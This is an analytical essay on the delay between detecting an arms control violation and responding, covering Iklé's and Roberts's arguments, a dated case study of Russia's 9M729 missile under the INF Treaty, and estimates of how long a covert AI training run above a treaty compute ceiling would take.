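# The Stages of Delay Between Detecting a Treaty Violation and an International Response

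## The question of what happens after detection

In arms control agreements, states promise to limit or give up certain weapons or military activities. They monitor one another's compliance with their own satellites and sensors (known in the treaties as national technical means), with inspectors, or through an international body. Public debate about these agreements has mostly been about whether anyone would notice cheating.

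Once someone detects a possible violation, the other parties have to establish what happened, decide whether it breaks the agreement, and find an effective response. This can take years, and a government that knows this may plan its violation around the delay.

### Iklé's argument

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, framed the problem in the way people still discuss it. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, he argued that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if the violator also fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He made the case to a wider public in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" Governments were then discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they were focusing too much on detection. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's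 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his argument that even a very high probability of detection will not stop a state "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction."

The probability that a violator loses its gain is *p* × *r*, where *p* is the chance that the other parties detect the violation and *r* is the chance that an effective response follows (the symbols are not Iklé's). An effective response stops the violation or removes its benefit, so a protest does not count. If inspection is excellent, with *p* at 0.95, but the will to respond is weak, with *r* at 0.1, the product is 0.095, and the violator keeps its gain about nine times in ten. Perfect detection would raise the product only to 0.1. A mediocre inspection system with *p* at 0.6, combined with an *r* of 0.5, gives 0.3. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site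 Inspections* (1989) sets out a similar formal framework, which covers both the probability of detection and the value that the evader places on evading.

Iklé sorted the possible consequences into four types and was pessimistic about most of them. He expected little of the first, world opinion, because the public forgets quickly. The second was the political reaction of the injured state. He saw some use for political and economic sanctions, though more against cautious violators than adventurous ones. He doubted that governments would keep them up, because the injured state might value other long-term policies more than punishing an evasion already accomplished. International organizations could help sustain the will to punish, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses.

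The remaining two types are military. Restorative measures bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement; if one side has secretly tested weapons, the other resumes testing. The trouble is that a violator facing only this has almost nothing to lose. It wins if nobody responds and is back where it started if somebody does, or as Iklé put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even." In the terms used above, its expected gain is (1 − *pr*) times the prize, which is positive unless detection and response are both certain. (This ignores whatever the cheating itself costs.)

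Iklé therefore put more trust in measures that go beyond restoration. The injured state would treat the violation as evidence of hostile intent, drop its negotiated restraint and arm itself to the point where the violator might end up worse off than before it cheated. By the same arithmetic, the loss must exceed about 2.3 times the prize at *pr* = 0.3, and nine and a half times at 0.095, for cheating to leave the violator worse off on average. Punishment on this scale would also require what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" from the injured state, a heavier defence burden and the risk of a sharper military competition, and a potential violator has to believe that its opponent will accept both.

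History offers him some support. In 1936 Germany openly sent troops into the Rhineland, which the Versailles and Locarno treaties had demilitarized. Detection was never in question, but the Hudson Institute's *Sanctions on Iran Won't Be Cranked Back Up* notes that no treaty party took enforcement action.

The Soviet Union built an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) studied this case in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, alongside Weimar and Nazi Germany, Iraq and North Korea. When the two sides signed the treaty, an illegal radar of this type seemed very unlikely because it was almost certain to be detected. Koch and colleagues believe the Soviet leadership went ahead because it expected an American reaction it could tolerate.

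Nothing deterred the violation in any of the four cases, although fear of detection and response had a partial effect on Weimar Germany and Iraq. Koch and colleagues admit that their sample is skewed, since they picked cases in which somebody had cheated. It cannot show how often fear of a response kept a government from cheating.

### Roberts's return to the question in 2001

Forty years after the *Foreign Affairs* article, Brad Roberts of the Institute for Defense Analyses asked whether Iklé's pessimism still held. He listed nine changes since 1961, several of which seem encouraging. The United States had become party to more than 30 arms control measures. Many of the treaties had their own commissions or inspectorates, and the UN Security Council had become a court of last resort for the most serious cases. Governments had also learned something about when sanctions work.

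Other changes made a response harder. Permitted defensive work in biology is hard to distinguish from prohibited offensive work, whereas a nuclear test either happens or it doesn't. In a treaty with many parties, a violation may threaten only a few of them, and Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in North Korea's cheating and East Asian states little in Iraq's. Restoration in Iklé's sense was sometimes not an option, because the United States was not going to answer Russian violations of the Biological Weapons Convention by rebuilding an arsenal it had renounced in 1969. Many allies had also come to distrust American evidence, though Roberts suspected that some found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it.

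He concluded that the context had changed fundamentally but the problem itself "hardly at all". He found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime in the violating state.

Roberts's two test cases, Iraq and North Korea, have since turned out very differently. Koch and colleagues still counted North Korea's violations as unresolved in 2018. The United States and its partners invaded Iraq in 2003, then failed to find the weapons of mass destruction they had alleged. Iraq complicates the usual reading of Iklé, in which the danger is that too little will follow detection, because it shows that a government can also respond with enormous force to an assessment that turns out to be wrong. Some of the delay in a response is time spent checking whether the assessment is right.

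### Five stages between a signal and a response

The clock starts with the first signal, the earliest piece of evidence that something prohibited may be going on. It stops with an effective response, and the time between the two is the response lag. Five stages fill it:

1. In confirmation, intelligence analysts gather further evidence and test innocent explanations, until they have an assessment on which their government is willing to act.
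2. In internal agreement, the ministries, agencies and political leaders of that government argue over what the evidence means and what to do, until they settle on a common position.
3. In consultation, the government shares what it can with its allies, until the ones it needs have accepted the case or it decides to go on without them.
4. In confrontation, the government puts the charge to the suspected violator, in private or in public, until the violator gives way or the accuser concludes that talking will not achieve anything more.
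5. In institutional action, the members of a treaty body or of the Security Council take up the case, until they agree on measures or a deadlock throws the matter back to individual states.

After detection, a government or an international body usually makes a compliance finding, a formal judgement that a party has broken the agreement. This finding is distinct from the evidence behind it. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft distinguishes monitoring, which is the gathering of data, from verification, which is a judgement that politicians make about the data. He writes that inspectors in the field may report an "ambiguity" but have no authority to call it a violation. Years can pass between a finding and an effective response.

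In real cases, these stages overlap and repeat rather than following in order. They overlap, for instance, when a government tips off international inspectors about a suspicious site and the inspectors then help confirm whether there was a violation. They repeated with North Korea, which made a deal with the United States in 1994, issued a joint statement with five other states in 2005 and faced a series of Security Council resolutions, committing new violations during this period.

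Governments can skip stages, but the response can still be slow. The ABM Treaty had only two parties, so the United States could press the Soviet Union over the Krasnoyarsk radar without going through two stages: a vote in an international body and agreement from its allies, who doubted that the violation was serious. This was the only one of the four cases in the study by Koch and colleagues that ended in peaceful success. Even so, the United States had to keep up its demand for more than six years, and the Soviet Union might have held out longer if Mikhail Gorbachev had not come to power.

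These delays are hard to measure because published dates mostly record announcements. The exact date of a Security Council vote is known, but there is usually no such record of when an analyst first took a satellite image seriously, and that moment may only look like a first signal in hindsight. Ifft notes that the commissions in which the United States and the Soviet Union discussed compliance worked in secret. Governments may also have reasons to keep quiet. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson model a state, such as the United States, that monitors compliance with the rules and can obscure a violation it has seen. They do not give that option to an international monitor such as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

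A response lag calculated from public dates is therefore best read as a minimum, and the missing time probably falls in the first two stages. This makes the later, public stages look like a larger share of the delay than they were. Even for Russia's 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile with an unusually full public record, the dates of the earliest stages are approximate and come from press reports.

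### The timing condition

Whether a response lag is too long depends on what the violator is doing with the time. Count from the day on which the violation begins. Let *S* be the time until the first signal, *L* the response lag, and *B* the time the violator needs to secure the benefit it is after. A response can deny the violator that benefit only if

*S* + *L* < *B*.

If a weapons programme needs ten years to produce a usable force (*B*), the first signal comes after three (*S*), and the response takes another six (*L*), the other parties respond with a year to spare. If the programme needs only six months, the same six-year lag makes the response more than five years too late, even if the first signal comes on the first day. Better detection can only reduce *S* to zero, so any further improvement has to come from *L* or *B*. Governments can shorten *L* by moving faster, and they can lengthen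 *B* if they can obtain an interim halt, which suspends the suspected activity while they establish the facts.

*B* involves some judgement because it depends on what the violator wants. A radar is useless until it works. A missile force may need to reach a certain size before it changes anyone's plans, while a single nuclear weapon may be enough.

A response can still be useful after the deadline has passed. Iklé's measures beyond restoration come after the event almost by definition, and they may discourage the next violator. But they do not stop the current violator from succeeding, and success can make that violator harder to punish. Roberts warned that illicit weapons could serve as trump cards against outside intervention, which would discourage a reaction in the sense Iklé had in mind.

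### What an AI agreement would limit

Proposals for international agreements on AI mostly limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the parties prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24. To check on each other, the parties would locate existing AI chips, track production of new ones and monitor how they are used.

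Chips and the data centers that house them are worth watching largely because they are physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that people can easily copy data and algorithms, whereas governments can count, find and withhold computing hardware. One company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Frontier developers cannot do without these chips, because the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months for a decade, an increase of around a millionfold.

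Compute is still only a proxy for what would concern the parties, the capability of the finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists two ways it can mislead. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, and a determined state could split one large training run across several small, innocent-looking data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that as violations require less compute, finding hidden computing capacity is the first part of enforcement to become intractable. What inspectors would see in practice may be closer to Roberts's murky biological case, even though the ceiling itself is about as clear as the line between testing and not testing a bomb.

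A covert training run, meaning training above an agreed ceiling that a party hides from the others, would make the timing condition very hard to meet. Training takes months and produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which their owner can copy as soon as training ends. Restoration is an awkward remedy here too. The injured states might restore the balance between the parties by training an equally powerful model of their own, but the agreement existed to prevent such training.

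No international treaty limiting AI training is in force as of early December 2026, and recent diplomacy has not come close to producing one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and that Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. In Geneva, UN talks on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject with a much longer diplomatic history, ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue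 discussions for two more years but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

There has never been an AI training treaty, so any estimate of how long a response to a violation would take is a projection from other arms control agreements and from drafts. The closest thing to a limit on training is a company's voluntary delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training phase of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation in the United States. A voluntary delay gives foreign governments nothing to verify and no right to complain.

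## A case in which every stage can be dated: Russia's 9M729 missile, 2008 to 2019

In late July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, which Russia had begun flight-testing about six years earlier. The dispute went on for another five years, until the treaty lapsed in August 2019. Testimony, annual reports and dated communiqués from the dispute show roughly how long each stage of the response took.

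### What the treaty banned and why the missile was hard to judge

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. They agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or conventional, and destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Each side could inspect certain sites on the other's territory until May 2001. After that, both had to rely on national technical means.

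The ban did not cover missiles carried by ships and aircraft, and the treaty let engineers test these on land from a fixed launcher that was used only for tests and was distinguishable from an operational one. A flight of 2,000 kilometres from such a launcher was therefore lawful if the missile was meant for a ship but a violation if it was meant for a truck, and the flight alone would not show which it was meant for.

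The treaty's rule for measuring range added a second difficulty. A new ballistic missile's range was the longest distance it had flown in a test, but a cruise missile's range was the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, even if it had never flown that far. A short test therefore did not prove that a cruise missile was legal, because cruise missiles can turn in flight and come down early. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes that a single flight would be unlikely to give analysts enough data to estimate the maximum range, and that they might also need estimates of the missile's fuel and weight.

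Russia used both rules, according to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a statement of November 2018. It first tested the missile, which it calls the 9M729, from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to distances under 500 kilometres. Viewed alone, the first set of tests could pass for lawful work on a naval missile, and the second for lawful work on a short-range army missile.

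To find a violation, the United States had to establish that the missile on the truck was the same one that had flown too far. The US State Department's *2020 Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020) says that the 9M729 closely resembled a permitted cruise missile for Russia's Iskander system. Russia was testing the permitted missile at the same test site, Kapustin Yar, and probably counted on it to disguise the 9M729.

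### The dates and the intervals

In the table below, a date is "official" if a government or NATO has stated it, "reported" if it rests on press accounts, and "disputed" if the sources disagree. Most of the dates come from the Congressional Research Service. The exact day an American official first named the missile in public comes from CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*.

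| Date | Step | Time since the previous dated step | Status of the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Flight tests begin | – | Official, from testimony in 2015; Coats says only "late 2000's" |
| Between 2008 and late 2011 | First US concern about the treaty | Unknown | Disputed |
| Late 2011 | The administration briefs Congress | 3 to 4 years after the first tests | Reported |
| May 2013 | First approach to Moscow | About 18 months | Official (US State Department) |
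| January 2014 | Briefing of a NATO committee | 8 months | Reported |
| Late July 2014 | US compliance finding | 6 months | Official |
| 11 September 2014 | First US-Russian meeting devoted to the dispute | About 6 weeks | Official |
| 15–16 November 2016 | First meeting of the treaty's Special Verification Commission on the dispute | 2 years 2 months | Official |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile | About 1 month | Reported; a US general confirmed the deployment in March 2017 |
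| 29 November 2017 | The United States names the missile in public | Almost 1 year | Official |
| 12–14 December 2017 | Second commission meeting | 2 weeks | Official |
| 20 October 2018 | President Trump announces withdrawal | 10 months | Official |
| 4 December 2018 | NATO endorses the finding; the United States sets a 60-day deadline | 45 days | Official |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States suspends its obligations and gives notice | 60 days | Official; Russia's own suspension is disputed (2 February or 4 March) |
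| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends | 6 months | Official |

About eleven years passed between the first tests and the end of the treaty, and the United States did not make its accusation public until roughly six years in. Official accounts tend to give a shorter period. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump to Withdraw the United States from the Intermediate-Range* cites nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings, and NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)* (2019) also gives nearly six years. Both count from the first approach to Moscow in 2013, which leaves out almost half of the time.

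Formal procedure accounts for only eight months of the delay, or about 6% of the total. The United States set a 60-day deadline, and the treaty required six months' notice. No other interval had a length fixed in advance.

The stages also happened out of order. Washington confronted Moscow eight months before it reportedly briefed NATO. From that briefing until December 2018, it tried to persuade its allies and the Russians at the same time.

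### From the first tests to the public finding, 2008 to 2014

Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state who handled the dispute, explained the early delay to Congress in 2015. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of her testimony, the United States knew in 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile but had no reason to assume it was illegal, because Russia could have been developing it for ships or aircraft. American analysts learned that it was ground-launched only later in the series of tests.

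Gottemoeller was defending her own administration. Coats, who served in the next one and had less reason to protect hers, gave a compatible account of how Russia disguised the tests. He did not say when analysts discovered the disguise, so it remains uncertain when American officials first became concerned.

In February 2014 two senators raised another possible motive, asking whether the administration had kept quiet to avoid disturbing the Senate's debate on New START, a 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. This could explain some of the early silence, but not the delay after February 2011. New START was in force by then, and Congress still had to wait until late that year for its briefing.

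The Obama administration's hopes for further arms control agreements might have influenced its response for longer. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, write that the administration wanted to pursue arms control, and that some of its officials understood that no new initiative would win enough support at home while the INF question remained unresolved. The administration therefore had reason both to keep the matter quiet and to settle it quickly.

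The 18 months between the briefings of Congress and the first approach to Moscow are the hardest part of the delay to explain. The administration may have wanted more data and more time to analyse it. But the Congressional Research Service's chronology implies that the administration had concluded by late 2011 that the tests broke the treaty. If so, it was no longer waiting for confirmation, and public accounts give no other reason for the delay.

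Russia first responded in 2013, saying that it had looked into the matter and considered the case closed. The United States found this unsatisfactory. In July 2014, after the NATO briefing that January, it published its finding in the State Department's annual compliance report, which neither named the missile nor described the evidence. President Obama wrote to President Putin to propose talks.

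### From the finding to the deadline, 2014 to 2018

The United States continued to withhold the missile's name for more than three years. Outside experts guessed at several candidates, some of which American officials later ruled out. The two governments disagree about how much Russia learned in private. Washington says it gave Moscow the designator of the launcher vehicle, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Podvig and Woolf consider it virtually certain that Russia could identify the missile from these details. They add that the United States never released the most important evidence, which showed that the missiles fired from the two kinds of launcher were identical.

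The secrecy was presumably meant mainly to protect sources. Coats complained that the Russians kept demanding more information to find out how the United States had caught them. But as Podvig and Woolf point out, the secrecy also left the two sides without an agreed set of facts to argue about, which they did have in the Krasnoyarsk case.

The American position shifted on 29 November 2017, when Christopher Ford of the National Security Council gave the missile's designation, 9M729, in a speech. According to Coats, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed only then, after four and a half years of talks. The admission was small, because Russia immediately added that the missile could not reach a banned range. Still, the United States gave up little to get it, since the missile's name could hardly have revealed much more about American intelligence if Moscow already had the launcher's designator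 and the test coordinates.

The treaty set up the Special Verification Commission to resolve questions of compliance. Either party could call a meeting, and the other had to attend. The United States did not call one until the autumn of 2016, more than two years after finding Russia in violation. Experts from the two countries had met in September 2014 and April 2015. Woolf (2014), in *Russia's Compliance with the INF Treaty*, records that the September meeting, in Moscow, did not "assuage" American concerns.

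Podvig and Woolf believe that bypassing the commission for so long hindered a constructive discussion. An earlier meeting might not have settled the case, because negotiators had designed the treaty's verification rules to eliminate the missiles of the 1980s, and the rules provided no way to check the range of a new one.

Russia finished testing, moved to production and, in December 2016, reportedly began deployment. A year earlier, Gottemoeller had told Congress that diplomacy was working to the extent that Russia knew its programme had been exposed and had not yet deployed the missile. She may have been right that exposure slowed Russia down, but Coats dates the end of the test programme to 2015, so the pause could also have been the time it normally takes to produce a missile and equip a unit.

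The Trump administration spent most of 2017 reviewing the problem. In December it announced that it would pursue diplomacy, research an American missile of the same class without breaching the treaty, and restrict exports to two Russian firms.

NATO moved slowly at first, then quickly. A week after that announcement, NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)* (2017) expressed only "serious concerns" about a Russian missile. In October 2018 the alliance's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said only that a violation was the "most plausible" assessment. By 4 December the alliance no longer expressed doubt, and the UK Government's *NATO Foreign Ministers' statement* declares that the 9M729 violates the treaty and strongly supports the American finding of a material breach, the legal term for a violation serious enough to justify suspending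 a treaty.

Between Stoltenberg's remark and the endorsement, President Trump announced on 20 October that the United States would leave the treaty, and American officials began sharing more intelligence. Defense Daily's *U.S. Officials Brief International Partners on INF Treaty Withdrawal* describes an October trip to Iceland, Estonia and Poland by Andrea Thompson, Gottemoeller's successor. Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* reports that Coats left for Brussels a week before the endorsement.

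The allies may have found the new evidence convincing. They may also have decided that an open split would only help Moscow now that the United States had made its decision. The speed of their change, after almost five years of briefings, suggests that the American decision strongly influenced them. But the American announcement and the latest briefings came within the same few weeks, so nobody outside those governments can separate their effects with confidence.

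### Russia's account

Russia's account differs on almost every point. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said on 26 November 2018 that the 9M729 was an upgrade of the lawful Iskander missile and had flown less than 480 kilometres when Russia fired it to its maximum range in September 2017. Podvig and Woolf infer that, in Russia's account, a different missile made the longer flight from a fixed launcher. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) notes that Coats's explanation of the two kinds of test, the most detailed the United States had given, came out later that week.

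Russian officials also complained that they were being asked to answer a charge without seeing the evidence. Stefanovich, in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, reports Russia's claim that the United States did not produce solid evidence even behind closed doors. He points out that intelligence has sometimes been wrong or politically charged, which is a reasonable objection after the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons.

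Podvig and Woolf nevertheless think that "by all indications" the American evidence was convincing. American allies who saw some of it agreed, though they may not have been impartial. Coats adds that Russia refused to answer questions about the fixed-launcher tests. Such a refusal would support the American case, but this account also comes from the United States. On balance the American finding looks sound, although the public has never been able to check its central claim.

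Russia also brought three charges of its own:

- It objected to rockets that the United States used as targets in missile defence tests, because they flew to banned ranges. The United States replied that these rockets had never carried weapons.
- It argued that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States replied that drones come home and fly again.
- It claimed that the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The United States replied that the launchers there lacked the software and equipment to do so.

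Coats dismissed these as false counter-accusations, but according to Stefanovich, Russia had raised the target rockets in 1999 and the drones in the early 2000s, years before the American finding. The launcher charge looks more like a reply to that finding, since NTI's *US-Russia Arms Control in Peril* (2019) dates it to 28 July 2014, around the same time.

It may also be the best of the three. The Congressional Research Service thought that the Mk-41 did not meet the treaty's definition of a banned launcher, but it called the definitions "somewhat circular" and suggested that Washington might take extra steps to reassure Moscow. Almost as soon as the treaty ended, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of this type. Stefanovich takes this as confirmation of what Russia had been saying. The test confirmed that such a launcher can work on land, but not that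 the ones in Romania could have done the same without modification, or that the United States had broken the treaty while it was in force.

His complaint about the Special Verification Commission is weaker, because Russia had the same right as the United States to call a meeting. He writes that the commission did not meet between 2003 and 2016 (the Congressional Research Service says it had not met since 2000), and that Russia blamed this on American unwillingness to address its concerns.

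In Geneva on 15 January 2019, less than three weeks before the deadline, Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that the missile could not fly to a banned range. In exchange, the United States would show that the launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile. Thompson argued that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile flies.

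She had a point, because a static display shows little about range, and a missile that lands after 480 kilometres in a demonstration might have fuel left. An exchange might still have given the two sides some shared facts, which they had lacked from the beginning. On 23 January Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and the press, but no American or NATO officials went.

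### Whether the withdrawal was an effective response

Russia kept the missile after the United States withdrew from the treaty. It had fielded several battalions by late 2018, and once the treaty ended in August 2019, no rule prohibited them.

The withdrawal more plausibly removed part of Russia's benefit from the violation. Coats believed that Russia wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while quietly building its own force. After August 2019 the United States was no longer bound, though this was only restoration in Iklé's sense.

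The response was also slow. In March 2019 the Pentagon expected that a new ground-launched cruise missile might be ready for deployment about 18 months after its first test, and that a ballistic missile would take at least five years. NATO had meanwhile ruled out new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. Besides Russia, Trump cited China as a reason for leaving the treaty. China had never been a party and was building missiles of this class.

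Russia may even have welcomed the end of the treaty. Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response* recounts that in 2005 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, reportedly asked his American counterpart how he would view a Russian withdrawal, and that in 2006 Ivanov called the treaty a relic of the Cold War. Stephen Rademaker, a witness before the House Armed Services Committee, warned that termination might reward Moscow when it should face the political consequences of ending the treaty. Stefanovich replies that leaving was never official Russian policy. That is true of Russia's public position, but it does not explain why Russia built the missile, if the American finding is right.

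The response lag therefore did not end while the treaty was in force. The eleven years run from the first tests to the end of the treaty, so the lag was at least that long.

If the benefit Russia wanted was a deployed missile, getting it took eight to nine years from the first flight tests. In the timing condition, *B* was about eight and a half years and *S* was close to zero, because the United States observed the tests from the start, even if it did not yet know what they meant. The United States therefore had more than eight years to respond, which was not enough.

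### Why these intervals are not typical durations

Several conditions peculiar to this dispute lengthened more than one interval. The exemption for naval missiles slowed confirmation, and Russia later used it as a defence. When inspections ended in 2001, both sides lost a way to settle the facts. Relations between the two countries deteriorated just as the finding came out, and a new American president then started another review. Estimating the delay for another treaty by adding up these intervals, as if each belonged to a separate stage, would therefore include delays specific to this dispute.

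In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, between the same two powers, the United States declared a violation within about a year of detecting the radar, compared with about six years for the 9M729.

A third potential dispute arose in 2007, when Russia tested the RS-24, a long-range missile with several warheads, which it declared to be a new type. Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally have violated the START treaty, a 1991 agreement on long-range weapons. The United States chose not to make an issue of it. By December, a statement from the START commission described the red-painted section on the missile's canister that would distinguish it from its predecessor. Because there was never a public accusation, an average response time calculated from public compliance findings would omit this case and be too long.

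## How much time a covert training run leaves

A covert training run would leave other governments far less time to respond than Russia's 9M729 missile did. The training could take from a few hours to most of a year, depending on how much computing it requires and how many chips the violator has. No AI training treaty is in force, so the evidence comes from commercial training runs, chip smuggling and draft agreements.

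### The violator's schedule

A government that wanted to train a model above an agreed limit would have to acquire chips, prepare a site, and carry out the main training run. It would usually train the model further, and then it would copy the weights or put them to use. Other governments could get a first sign of the violation at any of these steps.

Chips are probably the best source of an early signal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, partly because only a few companies make chips. Inspectors would count the chips as they leave the factory and again at declared sites, and would treat a shortfall as the signal.

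US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, have already produced signals like this. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, cites press reports that a Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, although Nvidia listed only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China. In another case, a broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation. Epoch still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled, so an inspection at this step may not stop smuggling.

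Preparing a site takes construction, cooling equipment and a large supply of electricity. Satellite images, building permits or utility records could reveal these before training begins.

During training, the chance of a signal depends on whether the chips are in a declared data center. In a declared one, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work to check that it was genuine. At an undeclared site they could do none of this, and the signal would have to come from intelligence or from someone involved. *Mechanisms to Verify* predicts that whistleblower programmes and interviews would work well for a wide range of claims, which would make them useful at every step.

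Developers usually refine a model after the main training run, in a step called post-training. A violator could also skip the main run and post-train a lawful model instead. The draft agreement that caps training at 10^24 FLOP therefore sets a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training.

Copying a model's weights takes little time unless the connection is slow. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a US-Chinese agreement in which monitored data centers would have very slow outside connections. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), copying a model out over such a network would take decades. A hidden site would not have this limit on its connection speed.

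If the first signal comes only when the violator starts using the model, a response can no longer stop the violator from having it. The response could still limit the benefit, because running many copies of a model also takes chips.

### Calculating the length of a run

The length of a training run follows from a simple formula:

run time = training compute / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

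Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training, so at 40% utilization it performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. On 1,000 of these chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes

10^24 / (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The table shows the same calculation for larger and smaller runs. It gives the number of chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same computing power.

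| Training compute (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days |

The shortest times are theoretical, because utilization falls when a developer spreads a small job over too many chips, and no developer would start a 40-year run. For the largest models, the formula matches outside estimates fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which would take about 113,000 H100s according to the formula. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts leading American training runs at about 100,000 chips.

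Two training runs of nearly the same size can differ greatly in length. In Epoch's data, ByteDance's MegaScale model took 21 days and used 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 180 days and used slightly less compute. Both would have exceeded a limit of 10^24 FLOP. A government that responded three months after training began could have stopped Falcon-180B halfway through, but MegaScale would have finished more than two months earlier.

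The ceiling matters just as much. *How to Catch a GPU* compares draft agreements and finds outright limits on training of 10^24, 10^25 and, in two of them, 10^27 FLOP. A violator with 10,000 chips could pass the lowest limit in about three days. Passing 10^27 takes more than nine months even with 100,000 chips. Saying that a covert run takes "months" is therefore misleading unless the run's size is given. The 10^27 limit gives the other parties more time to respond, but it also permits far more powerful models.

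A low ceiling also makes declared data centers harder to check. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes "compute accounting", in which an operator records what its chips have done and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 700,000 H100-hours. That is less than 0.1% of a year's work at a data center with 100,000 H100s, so the inspectors would have to account for nearly all of the chip-hours.

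### Why commercial runs last about three months

GPT-3 took 15 days to train in 2020. According to Epoch's table, whose latest entries date from July 2025, GPT-4 took 95 days, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100 days, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 89 days and Grok 3 took 90 days. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much computing as GPT-4 but took about as long to train, so the extra computing must have come from more and faster chips.

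Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier language-model training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. If that trend had continued from Grok 3, the longest runs would now take between five and six months, but the four large models above are a reason to doubt that it has.

Developers have a reason not to let runs grow indefinitely, which an Epoch report of 2022, *The Longest Training Run*, set out. A long run has to start early, with the hardware and algorithms of the day, and a competitor that starts later with better ones can overtake it. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date and trains for *d* years. The amount of arithmetic grows in proportion to *d*. If hardware and algorithms together improve by a factor of *g* each year, though, starting *d* years early reduces the value of that arithmetic by a factor of *g*^*d*. The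 result is proportional to *d* / *g*^*d*, which is greatest when

*d* = 1 / ln *g*.

Epoch currently estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. This makes *g* about 4 and *d* about 8.6 months. Epoch's own analysis gives the same median, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, and Epoch expects frontier runs to reach the limit around 2027.

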